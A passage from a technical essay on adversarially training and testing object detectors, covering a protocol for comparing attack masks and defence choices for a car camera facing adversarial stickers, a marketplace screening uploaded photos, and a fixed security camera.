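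An attacker may also combine attacks. Suppose two attacks do damage D₁ and D₂ to a linear model. Mixing them, with a share β of the first budget and 1 − β of the second, does damage βD₁ + (1 − β)D₂, which can't exceed the larger of the two. The CIFAR-10 classifiers behaved roughly like this, and mixing the faint and concentrated attacks lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. But combining a faint perturbation with a rotation or shift, which isn't a small addition to the image's pixels, lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% in a classifier that had trained on both separately. If an attacker can use both budgets in full, as PBCAT does in training, the damage to the linear model is D₁ + D₂.

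### A protocol for comparing masks

The core of a fair comparison is a grid with training masks in the rows and test masks in the columns:

| Trained on | Clean data | Box attack | Background attack | Whole-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Boxes | Cost of training | Same attack as in training | Does the detector lean more on the background? | Is protecting the objects enough? |
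| Background | Cost of training | Are the objects left exposed? | Same attack as in training | Is protecting the background enough? |
| Whole input | Cost of training | Does protection carry over to a milder attack? | Does protection carry over to a milder attack? | Same attack as in training |

A defender should compare every defence with the undefended detector, because one defence can beat another and still be worse than no defence. NIST recommends plotting accuracy against robustness and discarding any model that another one beats on both. On Waymo, early fusion with whole-image adversarial training would fail this test at all but the largest attack budgets.

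Whole-input and background training each need to be run at two attack budgets. The first is the same ε as box training. The second is set so that the attack damages the undefended detector as much as the box attack does. If whole-input training fails at the first budget and works at the second, the problem was attack strength. If it fails at both, the region is a more likely cause. Experimenters have to redo the matching for each detector and sensor.

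Single-step attacks are too weak for testing. Tramèr and Boneh used 100 steps with at least 20 random restarts, and added attacks that need no gradients. On handwritten digits, these gradient-free attacks cut accuracy to about 50% for a classifier that had seemed to resist three kinds of gradient attack. Tests of a detector should target classification and localisation separately, as well as any special part of the defence, such as a component that selects which sensor to rely on.

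A model should never score higher against an attacker who has strictly more options, a useful check that Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. If a detector scores higher under whole-input PGD than under box PGD at the same ε, the whole-input search failed to find a stronger perturbation that was available to it. The experimenter can then start that search from the box perturbation. The LiDAR detector SECOND fails the same check because it scored higher under attack than on clean scans, even though an attacker can always choose to change nothing.

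A camera-and-LiDAR detector needs tests with the camera under attack, the LiDAR under attack, and both. With three masks for each combination, that makes nine attacks. Adding a third sensor raises the number of combinations to seven and the number of attacks to 21. NIST warns that adversarial training may require too much computation as combinations multiply, but also that defences which consider only one sensor at a time are unlikely to be robust.

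The grid covers only small digital changes, so the protocol also needs conspicuous patches on objects, patterns beside them, and natural shifts such as fog or an unfamiliar city. Natural shifts matter for security too, because a defender often can't tell whether a model is under attack or just receiving unfamiliar inputs (*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, 2020).

The grid has six training conditions, counting both budgets for the background and whole-input rows, so running each five times makes 30 runs. Whole-image training in the PBCAT experiments took 34 hours on eight GPUs, and at that speed the 30 runs would take about six weeks. Five runs per condition are enough to detect large effects but not always small ones. The smallest gap in clean score between box-only and whole-input training on KITTI was 0.014. For that gap to be twice its standard error, the standard deviation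 of scores across repeated runs could be no more than about 0.011.

### Three cases

#### A driving camera and stickers on vehicles

The attacker can print bold patterns and put them anywhere on a vehicle, but can't edit the camera's image. They may be able to buy the same model of car and study its detector, so the defender should test against an attacker who has full knowledge of the network.

PBCAT's recipe is the best-supported starting point, but the evidence for it comes from detecting people, so it needs testing on vehicles. Training should include patches on vans, buses and motorbikes as well as cars, because protection on one kind of object carries over poorly to others. Attacks are probably very rare here, so by Raff and colleagues' formula even a small loss of clean performance matters a lot. The defender should therefore reject any version that misses noticeably more cars when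 there is no attack.

The tests should use patterns optimised against the finished detector and seen from many distances. Plain stickers of the same size would show how much of the drop in detection comes from covering the car rather than from the pattern. The tests should also include a tarpaulin or a large photograph of an empty road, the equivalent of the bag over the stop sign.

#### A service that receives uploaded images

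Suppose an online marketplace uses a detector to find banned goods in sellers' photographs. The seller controls every pixel, so a whole-image attack is realistic, and testing only against changes inside object bounding boxes could not be justified. But the seller has no reason to keep the changes faint, as long as buyers can still see what is for sale. People who pirate videos crop them, add a larger background or film a screen playing them, and sellers could alter their photographs in similar ways.

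Whole-image training is therefore a sensible part of the defence, but training should also sample crops, blurs, rotations and added borders. The tests should combine these transformations with pixel perturbations, since the CIFAR-10 results suggest that a detector that resists each type of change separately can still fail when the two are combined.

The marketplace may also tolerate a larger loss of clean performance than the carmaker. If 5% of uploads are attacks and all errors are equally bad, it can give up 5% of its accuracy. It has other defences too. Sellers can't see the network, so they have to learn from its decisions, and NIST notes that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An account that uploads hundreds of near-identical photographs is easy to spot. The marketplace can also retrain on the attacks it catches, although this prepares it only for attacks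 that someone has already tried.

#### A camera whose surroundings an attacker can alter

A security camera watching a yard should detect anyone who enters. An intruder could hang a poster on the fence or park a patterned van in view days before the break-in. Gilmer and colleagues' stop-sign example similarly lets the attacker change the area around the sign, and they cite work in which moving an object around the background made a detector miss other objects.

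Box-only training is a poor choice here because it never changes the background and, in theory, may teach the detector to rely on the background more. The defender should train with bold patches outside the boxes and perhaps a faint perturbation everywhere. Since the camera doesn't move, someone can mark the surfaces a visitor could reach and use them as the mask, which would include the fence, the ground and parked vehicles but not the sky or the upper floors.

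A fixed camera view also allows a defence that doesn't need a robust network, in line with Raff and colleagues' advice to change the system around the model. The software can compare a picture of the empty yard with yesterday's and alert a guard when a new object stays in place. The final tests should still include patterns on clothing, because an intruder who can hang a poster could also wear a printed pattern.
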